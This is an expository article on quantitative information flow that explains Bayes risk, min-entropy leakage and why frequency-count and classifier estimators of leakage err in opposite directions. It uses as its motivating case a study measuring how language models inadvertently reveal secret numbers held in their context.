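# Estimating how much a model's outputs reveal: frequency counts and classifiers when the output space is huge

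## Leakage as the success rate of the best possible guesser

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much a system's outputs reveal about its secret inputs. Some leakage is usually unavoidable. For example, a password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and every rejection rules out a candidate. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) uses this example to explain why leaks should be measured instead of forbidden. Election tallies and the running time of cryptographic code raise the same problem.

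Large language models are a new kind of system whose leakage can be measured. An assistant that manages someone's calendar or health records has that information in its context, the text a model processes before it writes a reply. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) placed a random number of one, two, four or eight digits in the contexts of eight commercial models, with an instruction never to reveal it. They then gave the models ordinary tasks unrelated to the number. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but in many cases a program trained on their replies to the ordinary tasks could work it out.

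A reviewer who checks whether a reply states, paraphrases or implies the number can miss a leak in the reply's length, formatting or style. A measure of leakage therefore has to start from how the probability distribution of replies shifts when the number changes, and how much that shift helps someone guess the number.

### Secret, output, prior and channel

The *secret* is the hidden value an observer tries to guess. It comes from a finite set, such as the 100 possible values of a two-digit number. The *output* is whatever the observer sees, which may be a number, a response time or a text. The *prior* gives the probability π(s) of each secret s before the observer sees any output. Fairoze and colleagues drew their numbers uniformly, so each two-digit secret had a prior probability of 1/100.

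The *channel* is the table of probabilities P(o|s) of output o when the secret is s. It has one row for each secret and one column for each possible output, and every row sums to 1. For a deterministic program, each row has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A language model that generates words partly at random spreads each row's probability over a great many columns.

The same theory covers several outputs produced under the same secret. Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bayes Security* that the whole sequence can be treated as a single vector output. For example, ten replies from a model with the same secret number in its context count as one output.

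### The best guess and its error

Suppose an observer knows the prior and the entire channel, sees output o, and may guess once. The best choice is the secret with the highest probability given o. By Bayes' rule, that is the secret with the largest product π(s)P(o|s). This product is also the probability that s and o occur together, so the largest products from all the columns add up to the probability of a correct guess. The Bayes risk is the probability that remains:

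R* = 1 − Σ_o max_s π(s)P(o|s)

No guesser can have a lower average error than R*, whatever their computing power. The *vulnerability* of the secret once the output is known is 1 − R*. Without any output, the best guesser names the most likely secret, so the prior vulnerability is max_s π(s).

Leakage compares the vulnerability after the guesser sees the output with the vulnerability before. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) defined *multiplicative leakage* as the ratio of the two and *additive leakage* as their difference. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio is Smith's *min-entropy leakage*, measured in bits. If the output does not help the guesser, the multiplicative leakage is 1 and the other two are 0.

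A small invented case shows the arithmetic. A model holds either 3 or 7 in its context, each with probability 1/2, and a user asks it for a random digit. The model tends to avoid the digit it is protecting:

| Secret | Reply "3" | Reply "7" | Any other digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Multiplying every entry by the prior of 1/2 gives the joint probabilities. For the reply "3" these are 0.05 and 0.20, so the best guess is 7. For the reply "7" they are 0.25 and 0.10, so the best guess is 3. For any other digit they are both 0.20, so the two guesses are equally good. The vulnerability is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.65, and the Bayes risk is 0.35. Guessing without seeing the reply succeeds half the time, so the multiplicative leakage is 1.3, the additive leakage is 0.15, and the min-entropy leakage is about 0.38 bits.

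Now suppose the secret is 3 with probability 0.9 and the channel is unchanged. The largest products all fall in the row for 3 (0.09, 0.45 and 0.36) and add up to 0.9, which is the guesser's success rate without any output. The guesser picks 3 whatever the reply, so nothing leaks by any of the three measures. The reply still changes how confident the guesser is, because "3" is four times as likely under one secret as under the other.

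A success rate therefore means little without knowing the prior. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues illustrate this with membership inference, in which an attacker tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. If one record in ten was in the training data, an attacker who always answers "no" is right 90% of the time without learning anything.

An evaluator who does not know the real prior can look for the one that maximizes leakage. Braun and colleagues proved that multiplicative leakage is greatest under a uniform prior, so drawing secrets uniformly tests the worst case by that measure. The leakage then equals the sum of the largest entry in each column of the channel, which is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.3 for the table above. Additive leakage can be greatest under a different prior, but that prior is always uniform over some subset of the secrets.

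Vulnerability is also an average over outputs, and the guesser's chance of success after a single run can differ greatly from it. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) discusses a program with three possible secrets, of prior probability 7/8, 1/16 and 1/16, whose output shows only whether the secret was the common one. With probability 7/8, the output shows that it was, and the guesser becomes certain. Otherwise, the guesser must choose between two equally likely secrets, and the chance of success drops from 7/8 to 1/2. Averaged over both outputs, the chance of success rises to 15/16. The average can never fall below the prior vulnerability, because a guesser can always ignore the output.

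### Two equally likely secrets

Many privacy questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a user has a particular illness. Fairoze and colleagues framed their general attack in this way, as a guess at one yes-or-no fact about the context. When the two answers are equally likely, the Bayes risk depends only on how far apart the two rows of the channel lie. The relevant distance between rows a and b is the *total variation distance*:

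TV = ½ Σ_o |P(o|a) − P(o|b)|

It is 0 when the rows are identical and 1 when no output can occur under both secrets.

The link to the Bayes risk takes two steps. The larger of any two numbers equals half their sum plus half the absolute difference between them. Applied to every column and added up, this makes the sum of the column maxima ½(1 + 1) + TV, or 1 + TV. The prior then multiplies every entry by 1/2, so the vulnerability is (1 + TV)/2 and

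R* = (1 − TV)/2

*Bayesian Advantage of Re-Identification Attack in the Shuffle Model* (Su, Cheng and Wang, 2025) states the identity in terms of the probability of success, as a well-known fact about the games cryptographers use to define security. In the table of digits, the two rows differ by 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the total variation distance is 0.3 and the Bayes risk is 0.35, which matches the direct calculation.

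By this identity, if anyone can guess between two equally likely secrets with a true success rate of 65%, the total variation distance between the two output distributions is at least 0.3. The identity also extends to larger sets of secrets. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues divide the Bayes risk by the error of blind guessing and look for the prior that minimizes this ratio. They prove that this worst-case prior puts probability 1/2 on each of the two secrets whose output distributions are furthest apart, and that the ratio is then 1 minus the total variation distance between those distributions.

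### Why one guess and not mutual information

By 2009 most researchers in the field had settled on a different measure, Shannon's mutual information, which is the average number of bits by which an output reduces the entropy of the secret. Entropy is the expected number of bits needed to transmit the secret efficiently. Smith objected that a secret can have very high entropy and still be easy to guess in one try.

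His argument rests on two short programs. Both receive a uniformly random whole number of 8k bits, or 32 bits when k = 4. Program A prints the number if it is a multiple of 8 and prints 1 otherwise. Program B always prints the number's last five bits.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 4.17 bits | 5 bits |
| Vulnerability after the output | just over 1/8 | 1 in 134 million |
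| Min-entropy leakage | about 29 bits | 5 bits |

Mutual information ranks program B as slightly worse, even though program A reveals the entire secret one time in eight and program B always leaves 27 bits completely unknown. Fano's inequality, the classical way to turn remaining entropy into a minimum error rate, does not solve this problem. For program B it gives a minimum of 0.8125, while the true error rate is 0.9999999925.

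The two kinds of measure can also disagree in the other direction. Braun and colleagues compare two channels, each with three secrets and three outputs. Under a uniform prior, both raise the guesser's success rate from 1/3 to 2/3, but one has a capacity (its highest mutual information under any prior) of 1/3 of a bit and the other 2/3 of a bit. *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019) notes that some systems have several bits of mutual information and no min-entropy leakage. The table of digits with its 0.9 prior is a mild case, with about 0.05 bits of mutual information and zero one-guess leakage. Zero one-guess leakage therefore does not prove that the outputs are independent of the secret.

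Smith himself had reservations about measuring leakage with any single number. A program that prints all but the last three bits of the secret has almost exactly the same min-entropy leakage as program A, but its observer always narrows the secret down to eight candidates and never learns it for certain. This program is more dangerous than program A if the attacker is allowed several guesses, but program A is more dangerous if a wrong guess raises an alarm, because its attacker knows when the answer is certain. Smith defended the one-guess measure on the grounds that m guesses succeed with at most m times the probability of one, so a secret that can be found in a practical number of guesses must already be noticeably vulnerable to the first. Later researchers extended the measure to guessers with other goals under the name g-vulnerability, of which the one-guess measure is the simplest case.

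The one-guess measure is a sensible starting point for a password or an account number in a model's context, because a thief typically gets only a few attempts before the account locks.

### Black-box access and the size of the output space

All these formulas require the channel. An analyst can derive it from the code of a short program, but Cherubin and colleagues observe that this is often impractical for a real system because of its size, its complexity or some unknown factor. The alternative is a *black-box* evaluation, in which the evaluator can run the system or see samples from it but cannot read its internals or its probabilities. In *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (2020), Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues distinguish evaluators who can query the system themselves from those who must use samples supplied by a third party.

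Fairoze and colleagues queried the model as any paying customer would, seeing the sampled text but not the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Because they wrote the contexts themselves, they knew the secret behind every reply. They regard their measurements as lower bounds on what someone with access to a model's internals could extract.

Even with access to the model's internals, the Bayes risk would be hard to compute. The weights let one calculate the probability of any reply under any secret, but the formula for R* sums over every possible reply. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 50,000^100 forms, or about 10^470. The channel for a two-digit secret and replies of this length therefore has 100 rows and about 10^470 columns, compared with two rows and three columns in the table of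 digits, and nobody can add up that many column maxima one by one.

That leaves estimation from samples, which researchers do in two main ways. One is to count how often each output occurs with each secret and use the observed frequencies in place of the channel's true probabilities. The other is to train a classifier to guess the secret from the output and use its error on samples kept out of training to estimate the Bayes risk. Counting is older and simpler, but it depends on outputs repeating, and 100-token replies from a language model rarely do.

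## Counting frequencies, and the two opposite ways it errs

Counting starts from n samples, each of which pairs a secret with the output it produced. The evaluator tallies how often each secret s occurs, written n(s), and how often it occurs together with output o, written n(s,o). The frequency estimate of the channel is

P̂(o|s) = n(s,o) / n(s)

As n grows, these frequencies approach the true probabilities, so any leakage figure computed from them eventually becomes correct. Until then, the figure depends on how the evaluator computes it from the table, and the two common methods err in opposite directions.

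In an invented example, two systems each hold a secret that is equally likely to be a or b, and each outputs a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000. System A ignores the secret and picks any number at random. System B picks a random even number if the secret is a and a random odd number if it is b. The best strategy for guessing the secret from the output is right half the time with system A and every time with system B, so the true min-entropy leakage is 0 bits for A and 1 bit for B. An evaluator who knows only that the secrets are equally likely draws 1,000 samples from each system.

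### The plug-in estimate is too high on average

The plug-in estimate treats the observed table as if it were the true channel. Its vulnerability is the sum of the largest frequency in each column:

V̂ = Σ_o max_s n(s,o)/n

With 1,000 samples and a million possible outputs, the expected number of pairs of samples that share an output is about 0.5. Nearly every observed output therefore occurs once, with one secret, and seems to identify that secret with certainty. Each such output adds 1/1,000 to the sum, which is exactly 1 for system B and averages 0.99975 for system A. The plug-in estimate is about 1 bit of leakage for both systems, although system A leaks nothing.

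The upward error is general, and the proof is short. Take any output o, and let s* be the secret with the largest true joint probability p(s*,o). In every set of samples, the largest frequency in the column is at least the frequency of s*. The same must hold for the averages over all possible sets of samples:

E[max_s n(s,o)/n] ≥ E[n(s*,o)/n] = p(s*,o) = max_s p(s,o)

Adding up the columns gives E[V̂] ≥ V, where V is the true vulnerability. This follows from Jensen's inequality because the maximum is a convex function. The overestimate is small when one secret dominates a column, because that secret has the highest count in almost every set of samples. It is large when the secrets are nearly tied and the counts are low, because the maximum is then the count of whichever secret happened to come up more often.

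When the evaluator knows the prior, multiplicative and additive leakage have this bias too. The proof does not cover min-entropy leakage, because taking a logarithm lowers the average slightly. However, *Statistical Estimation of Min-Entropy Leakage* (Chothia and Kawamoto, 2014) reports experiments in which the plug-in estimate was slightly above the true value.

### The lookup classifier's success rate is too low on average

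The other way is to turn the table into a classifier and test it. This lookup classifier predicts the secret seen most often with an output, or the most likely secret overall if the output is new. Statisticians call it the discrete histogram rule, and *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data* describes it as by far the most used rule of its kind. The evaluator builds it from one part of the samples and measures its error on the rest, the held-out data.

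This estimate tends to understate leakage. No guesser, including the trained classifier, has a true error below the Bayes risk. The held-out samples weren't used in training, so the classifier's error on them equals its true error on average, and its measured success rate is at most V on average. The average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, so with a known prior, the estimated min-entropy leakage is also at most the true value on average. A single measurement can still exceed the true value by chance.

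In the example, suppose the evaluator trains on the 1,000 samples and tests on new ones. The coverage, which is the probability that a new output has already appeared in the training samples, is about 0.1%. For system B, the lookup classifier is always right on that 0.1% and right half the time on the rest, so its success rate is 50.05%. Cherubin and colleagues derived a general formula for a smaller system of the same kind, with 10,000 outputs that belong alternately to two secrets. With q outputs and n training samples, the classifier's error is ½(1 − 1/q)^n, which gives 0.4995 for system B.

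| | True vulnerability | Plug-in estimate | Lookup classifier on new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5 | 0.99975 | 0.5 |
| System B | 1 | 1 | 0.5005 |

The plug-in estimate is right about system B and the lookup classifier is right about system A, but neither distinguishes the two systems.

The plug-in sum counts, for each output, the samples that carry its most common secret. The lookup classifier gets these same samples right when it is tested on its own training data. The plug-in vulnerability is therefore the classifier's training accuracy, and the gap between the two estimates is what machine learning researchers call overfitting. The true vulnerability lies between the two estimates' averages. A wide gap, such as the one from 0.5005 to 1 for system B, means there are too few samples to estimate the vulnerability reliably by counting.

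### From an anonymous remailer to general tools

Researchers developed the statistics of counting for mutual information first. In *Statistical Measurement of Information Leakage* (2010), Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha wanted to measure leaks in running software without building a mathematical model of it. They tested Mixminion, an anonymous remailer whose nodes collect encrypted messages, reorder them and forward them together so that an observer cannot match senders with recipients. The secret was the order in which three test messages entered a node, and the output was the order in which they left, so the table had six rows and six columns.

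In 1,000 trials, the node sent the messages out in the same order about 90% of the time, whatever order they had arrived in. The other orders were slightly more common with some secrets than with others. The capacity of the observed table, its maximum mutual information, was 0.023 bits, which could have been a small leak or noise.

Chatzikokolakis and colleagues based their correction on what a system with no leak would produce. If there are I secrets and J outputs, and the output is independent of the secret, then 2n times the plug-in mutual information approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with (I−1)(J−1) degrees of freedom. (Mutual information here is in nats, the natural-logarithm unit, each about 1.44 bits.) The average estimate for a leak-free system is therefore about (I−1)(J−1)/(2n) instead of 0. They showed that, for large n, the estimate is too high by about the same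 amount on average when there is a leak. Their correction subtracts this amount and replaces any negative result with 0.

The same distribution provides a test for zero leakage. If the uncorrected estimate falls inside the 95% range for a leak-free system, it is no evidence of a leak, and the confidence interval runs from 0 to an upper limit. If it falls outside that range, the interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the first Mixminion experiment, the top of the leak-free range was 0.0355 bits, so the observed 0.023 bits could easily be noise.

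A second experiment, with 10,000 trials, also recorded the number and size of the packets, which produced 436 different outputs. The estimate was 0.0249 bits, with an interval from 0 to 0.0414, so again there was no evidence of a leak. For a table of this size, the formula gives a correction of about 0.16 bits, which is six times the estimate, so the conclusion depends heavily on the correction being right.

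A single test also cannot distinguish zero leakage from a very small leak. To distinguish them, the 2010 paper proposes repeating the whole analysis 40 times and examining how much the estimates vary. Their variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n² if nothing leaks and 1/n if something does, so a large enough n separates the two cases.

*A Tool for Estimating Information Leakage* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2013) implements these methods in leakiEst, a program that reads a list of secret-output pairs. In one demonstration, a Java program generated two random numbers from 1 to 10, showed the first and kept the second secret. With Java's ordinary random number generator, leakiEst found a leak of about 0.5 bits, which was clear after about 150 observations. With the secure generator, the estimate never rose above the limit for zero leakage.

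Later versions of leakiEst can find that limit by shuffling, as Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic explain in *User Manual for leakiEst v.1.4*. Shuffling the secrets among the outputs destroys any real connection between them, so any remaining mutual information is due to chance. The tool reports a leak only if the original, uncorrected estimate exceeds the 95% limit for shuffled data.

One example in the manual looks much like system A. The secret is whether a piece of JavaScript is malicious, which is at most 1 bit of information, and the output is the size of the script. The limit for shuffled data was 0.853 bits, probably because few scripts have exactly the same size. The corrected estimate was 0.147 bits, and the verdict was zero leakage. But with a limit that high, the test could hardly have detected a leak unless it was almost complete.

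*LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) also automates the sampling. A programmer marks the secret and observable values in a Java program, and the tool runs the program until it has enough samples for a stable estimate. One test used a protocol that lets a group of diners find out whether one of them has paid the bill without revealing who. The announcements themselves did not reveal the payer, but the payer had to send payment details to the waiter first and so tended to announce late. After 2,600 runs with four diners, LeakWatch estimated that the order and content of the announcements revealed 1.15 of the 2 bits of information about the payer's identity. Its estimate of the min-entropy leakage was 0.47 bits after 6,080 runs. When every diner waited 100 milliseconds before announcing, LeakWatch found no leak in 5,700 runs.

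Both tools correct only their estimate of mutual information. For min-entropy leakage, they report the raw plug-in estimate. Chothia and Kawamoto acknowledged that this estimate should be corrected downward and said they were still looking for a suitable correction.

In the meantime they supplied a confidence interval. Their method looks for the highest and lowest vulnerability among the probability tables that a chi-squared test on the observed counts would not reject at the 5% level. It does the same for the prior, and combining the results gives an interval with more than 95% confidence. The test requires that at most a fifth of the non-zero expected counts be below 5. In the even-odd example, almost every observed count is 1, so the interval would be meaningless.

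### Both errors in one set of location data

Cherubin and colleagues compared leakiEst with their own tool, F-BLEAU, on real locations in San Francisco. The secret was a user's true location, and the output was that location after a privacy mechanism had altered it. The researchers computed the true leakage directly from each mechanism's definition. F-BLEAU trains several classifiers, including the lookup classifier, and uses the held-out error of whichever converges fastest. The table gives min-entropy leakage in bits; a higher ν means less noise.

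| Mechanism | ν | True leakage | leakiEst | F-BLEAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar geometric | 2 | 1.988 | 2.585 | 1.862 |
| Planar geometric | 4 | 2.638 | 2.859 | 2.591 |
| Planar geometric | 8 | 2.996 | 3.105 | 2.983 |
| Blahut-Arimoto | 2 | 1.501 | 1.481 | 1.479 |
| Blahut-Arimoto | 4 | 2.304 | 2.305 | 2.310 |
| Blahut-Arimoto | 8 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 2.746 |

The planar geometric mechanism adds random noise and can report any of 115,600 locations. At ν = 2, seeing the reported location makes the best possible guesser about 4.0 times as likely to be right, but leakiEst's estimate implies 6.0 times and F-BLEAU's implies 3.6. leakiEst overestimates because of the plug-in bias. With 100,000 samples spread over so many locations, many columns hold only a few counts, and the largest count in a column is often the largest by chance. F-BLEAU underestimates because its figure comes from the success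 rate of a classifier that had not yet learned to guess as well as possible. Both errors shrink as the noise falls.

The Blahut-Arimoto mechanism concentrates its reports on very few locations. At ν = 2, the 100,000 samples contained only 19 different outputs. Counting works well with so few outputs, and the two tools agree to within 0.01 bits. Some of the remaining errors are opposite to the expected bias, with leakiEst slightly low at ν = 2 and F-BLEAU slightly high at ν = 4 and ν = 8. The biases hold only on average, and differences this small could be due to chance.

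leakiEst's test for evidence of leakage came out negative for all six systems in the table, with the message "Too small sample size". For the planar geometric mechanism at ν = 2, a user would therefore have seen an estimate that was 0.6 bits too high next to a finding of no evidence for any leak.

### Why low coverage can also make leakage look small

The plug-in bias seems to contradict a more recent paper, *Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis* (2025). In it, Lee, Minocha and Böhme warn that existing statistical methods severely underestimate leakage when the samples miss many of the possible secret-output pairs. They consider this dangerous because it makes a vulnerable program look safe.

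They measure mutual information and say that its raw plug-in estimate is too high, so there is no contradiction. The underestimates come from the correction that LeakWatch applies, known in statistics as the Miller-Madow correction. It subtracts (I−1)(J−1)/2n, a formula from the Mixminion study, where I and J are the numbers of different secrets and outputs in the samples. When coverage is low, it often subtracts too much.

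Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, in *Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2019), had identified the reason. The formula is reliable only if every secret can produce every output with a probability that is not too small. For a system sampled as a whole, their more general expression for the bias simplifies to (K − I − J + 1)/2n, where K is the number of secret-output pairs that can actually occur. If all pairs can occur, K equals I × J and the expression reduces to the old formula. In system B each number can occur with only one secret, so K is a million instead of two million, and the bias is −1/2n, which is practically zero. The raw estimate for system B needs no correction, but the standard correction subtracts about 0.72 bits from it.

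The mutual information estimates for the two example systems, each from 1,000 samples, are as follows:

| Mutual information, in bits | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 1 |
| Plug-in estimate | about 1 | about 1 |
| After the Miller-Madow correction | about 0.28 | about 0.28 |
| After subtracting the average for shuffled data | about 0 | about 0 |

With low coverage, a corrected estimate of mutual information therefore understates leakage for a system like B. So does the lookup classifier's held-out success rate, which measures one-guess leakage. The uncorrected plug-in estimate of vulnerability is too high on average, and in most cases so is the plug-in estimate of mutual information.

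The correction can even produce impossible results. If no output repeats, J equals n and the correction is close to (I−1)/2 nats. With four equally likely secrets, that is 2.16 bits, more than the 2 bits that can leak, so the corrected estimate is negative.

*Stopping-Time Leakage in Blind Quantum Delegation* (2026) uses the method in the last row of the table, subtracting the average over 200 shuffles from the plug-in mutual information. The paper calls this a heuristic because shuffling measures the bias when nothing leaks, which may differ from the bias when something does. It therefore adds a lower bound from held-out data, fitting a guesser's probabilities on half of the samples and evaluating them on the other half, over 20 random splits.

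Lee and colleagues instead try to reconstruct the missing part of the table. They borrow a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed from the number they saw only once or twice. In the version that worked best, each secret has its own survey and the outputs are the species. The method has four steps:

1. Reduce the observed frequencies, most strongly for rare outputs, because an output that happened to appear in a small sample is on average less common than its frequency suggests.
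2. Estimate how many outputs are missing for this secret from the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice, and share the freed probability among them.
3. Assign these probabilities to outputs that have appeared with other secrets, favouring the common ones, and swap values where necessary so that no unseen pair is likelier than a seen one.
4. Compute the mutual information of the completed table and subtract a smaller version of the Miller-Madow correction.

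They tested the method on 22 variants of five small programs, including a robot's random walk and a smart electricity grid. They used four sample sizes for each variant, from half to five times the number of cells in the table, which gave 88 configurations. They repeated each one 30 times and took the estimate from a million runs as the truth. The raw plug-in estimate was too high in all 88 configurations. The Miller-Madow estimate was too low in 50, and the new estimate was too low in 7. The new estimate was closer to the truth than the plug-in estimate in every configuration.

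However, the new method's mean squared error was not significantly different from the Miller-Madow estimate's at the three smaller sample sizes, and it was higher at the largest. Its main advantage is therefore the direction of its errors. Avoiding underestimates is useful in a security test, but it is not enough by itself, because always reporting the maximum possible leakage would also avoid them.

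The new method looked better on location data with 400 secrets and 115,600 outputs. Even the largest sample, 819,200 observations, was less than 2% of the number of possible secret-output pairs. The Miller-Madow estimate was far too low and often negative. Except at the smallest sample size, the plug-in estimate's mean squared error was 1.3 to 10.9 times that of the new estimate, depending on the mechanism and the sample size.

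Even so, no improvement in counting can separate systems A and B with 1,000 samples. About 61% of the time, the data from either system are 1,000 different numbers, each paired with a secret that is equally likely to be a or b. A method that checks only whether two outputs are identical must then give both systems the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least half a bit for one of them. Anyone who looks at the numbers themselves can see within a few dozen samples that system B gives even numbers for one secret and odd numbers for the other.

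## How many samples counting needs

How many samples counting needs depends mainly on coverage, the chance that a new output has already appeared in training.

### Coverage and the lookup classifier's error

Suppose a system has k possible outputs, all equally likely. One sample misses a particular output with probability 1 − 1/k, and n independent samples all miss it with probability (1 − 1/k)^n. Coverage is therefore

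C = 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−n/k)

Cherubin and colleagues use this to approximate the lookup classifier's error. They assume that the classifier makes the best possible guess for any output it has met before, with an average error of R*. For a new output, its error is that of blind guessing, R₀ = 1 − max_s π(s). Together these give

error ≈ C × R* + (1 − C) × R₀

System B, in which even numbers belong to one secret and odd numbers to the other, has R* = 0 and R₀ = ½. With a million outputs, the error is ½e^(−n/1,000,000):

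| Samples | Coverage | Lookup classifier's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.4995 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.452 |
| 693,000 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.184 |
| 3,900,000 | 98% | 0.01 |

An evaluator with 100,000 samples would report a min-entropy leakage of about 0.13 bits, when the true figure is 1 bit.

The formula fits the one experiment that matches its assumptions. For a system like B with 10,000 outputs, it predicts an error of 0.1 after about 16,100 samples and 0.01 after about 39,100. Cherubin and colleagues needed 15,953 and 38,119 samples to reach those errors.

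Most systems do not match the assumptions so well. When different secrets can produce the same output, one sample of each output is not enough, and the formula is too optimistic. Suppose an output comes from secret a 60% of the time and from secret b 40% of the time. The best guess is a, which is right 60% of the time. A classifier trained on one sample of this output predicts whichever secret produced that sample, which is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). With 25 samples, its success rate is still only 57%.

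Outputs are rarely equally likely. Suppose ten outputs share half the probability and the rest of the million share the other half. Coverage then reaches 50% within 1,000 samples. But if each output still belongs to one secret, reducing the error to 0.01 takes 6.4 million samples, compared with 3.9 million when all outputs are equally likely, because each rare output is half as likely as it was in that case.

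### The worst case for two secrets

The plug-in estimate has its worst trouble with systems that leak nothing. For two equally likely secrets, the Bayes risk is (1 − TV)/2, and the total variation distance TV is half of what statisticians call the L1 distance, so

R* = ½ − L1/4

and estimating the Bayes risk amounts to estimating an L1 distance.

System A ignores its secret, so its two rows are identical and the true distance is 0. With n samples from each secret, both counts for an output average n/k, but each varies by about √(n/k), so they seldom match exactly. The distance sums the absolute differences, which cannot cancel. Once n is several times k, the estimated distance is about 1.13√(k/n), which makes the estimate of R* too low by 0.28√(k/n). For a million outputs, reducing that error to 0.01 takes about 800 million samples from each secret.

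Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017) prove in *Minimax Estimation of the L1 Distance* that this growth rate is the general worst case. Over all pairs of distributions on k outputs, the largest mean squared error of the plug-in distance is of order k/n once n is at least of order k. The plug-in estimate therefore needs many more samples than there are outputs.

They also show that their best estimator has a worst-case squared error of order k/(n ln n), and that no method can improve on that rate. The estimator becomes accurate once n is much larger than k/ln k. The result requires n to be no larger than some fixed power of k. It also leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the number of samples needed grows with k but doesn't give an exact sample size.

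The improvement comes from how the estimator handles outputs whose probabilities under the two secrets, p and q, are close. When it is clear from the counts which probability is larger, the estimator uses the difference between the two frequencies, which has no bias. Otherwise, it replaces |p − q| with a polynomial whose degree grows like ln n. The plug-in estimate is biased because the absolute value has a sharp corner at p = q, but a polynomial in p and q can be estimated without bias. The polynomial introduces a small approximation error, which is less than the statistical error it removes.

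For a million outputs, ln k is about 14, so the reduction could be worthwhile. For 100-token replies, which have 10^470 possible forms, ln k is about 1,080, so the requirement falls from the order of 10^470 samples to the order of 10^467.

When outputs are continuous, no sample size guarantees an accurate estimate of the Bayes risk, R*. Jiao and colleagues cite a classical result that, for any estimator, any sample size and any figure below ¼, some pair of distributions makes the expected error in R* at least that large. With two equally likely secrets, R* lies between 0 and ½, so an evaluator who ignored the data and always answered ¼ would do as well as any estimator in the worst case.

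### Estimating the best error without achieving it

The best estimator needs fewer samples than a good classifier does. *Estimating the Fundamental Limits is Easier than Achieving the Fundamental Limits* (Jiao, Han and colleagues, 2017) considers three ways to find the Bayes error of a dataset: estimating it directly, training the best classifier possible and measuring its error on new data, and using a classifier's training error.

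The paper compares the three approaches for two equally likely classes, where the output distribution of one class is known. If that distribution is uniform over k outputs, the direct estimate needs many more than k/ln k samples in the worst case, and the other two approaches need many more than k. Even an infinite test set would not help the expert with the classifier, because a larger test set measures the classifier's error more precisely but does not reduce it.

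A classifier has to determine which secret is more likely for each output separately. The Bayes risk is a single sum over all outputs, and an estimate of it can be accurate even if most of the terms are unknown.

Among 10,000 samples from system A or B, each with a million equally likely outputs, about 50 pairs share an output. Both samples in such a pair always have the same secret in system B, but only about half the time in system A. The evaluator can therefore tell the two systems apart with near certainty, although a lookup classifier trained on all 10,000 samples from system B would have an error of 0.495.

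This shortcut relies on the repeated outputs being typical of the rest. If a system leaks only through its rare outputs, the pairs will make it look safe. The worst-case rates cover such systems, so they require far more than 10,000 samples.

Jiao and colleagues trace the difference to bias. The classifier and the plug-in estimate each err in one direction on average, while the direct estimator can err in either. The direct estimator has a drawback for security evaluations, though. It only indicates what someone who knew the whole channel could do, while a classifier with a low held-out error is a working attack.

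### Many secrets and leakage as a ratio

Counting needs more samples when there are many secrets and the evaluator wants leakage as a ratio or in bits. Boreale and Paolini (2014), in *On Formally Bounding Information Leakage by Statistical Estimation*, studied deterministic programs. If the secrets are equally likely, the multiplicative leakage of such a program is the number of different outputs it can produce. The analyst has to estimate that number from a sample of outputs, to within a chosen factor and with high probability.

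They prove that no estimator can do this for every program and every distribution of secrets. Boreale (2014) explains why in *On formally bounding information leakage in deterministic programs*, a talk on the same work. A program may produce a vast number of different outputs whose total probability, ε, is tiny, and it takes about 1/ε runs on average before one of them appears.

Even when secrets are uniformly distributed, the analyst still needs about as many runs as there are secrets, divided by the square of the allowed factor. Boreale compares a program that always returns 0 with one that returns 1 if the secret is 42 and 0 otherwise. Their leakage ratios are 1 and 2. With a 32-bit secret, the second program returns 1 only about once in 4.3 billion runs, so distinguishing the two is hardly easier than trying every secret.

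The example gives little cause for alarm, because the chance of guessing the secret rises only from 1 in 4.3 billion to 2 in 4.3 billion, so the additive leakage is practically zero. If the secret is instead a two-digit number, trying all 100 values is easy.

Boreale and Paolini found that upper limits on leakage are difficult to establish, but lower limits are possible without knowing the output distribution. If all k possible outputs are equally likely, m runs produce an average of k(1 − (1 − 1/k)^m) different outputs, so the analyst can estimate k from the number observed. If 1,000 runs produce 1,000 different outputs, their formula gives a lower limit of about 8,000 possible outputs with 99.9% confidence, but the result sets no upper limit.

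With more runs, the lower limit can be quite close to the true value. In one experiment in Boreale's talk, a program had about 67 million equally likely outputs, or 26 bits, and 500,000 runs gave a lower limit equal to 96% of the true number of bits. For another program, the figure was 72% when the outputs had very unequal probabilities, and 98% when the analyst chose inputs that made the probabilities more even.

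*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2020) covers systems with random outputs. Its measure, maximal leakage, is the logarithm of the greatest factor by which seeing the output can improve someone's chance of guessing any function of the secret. It equals the min-entropy leakage under a uniform prior over all secrets that can occur.

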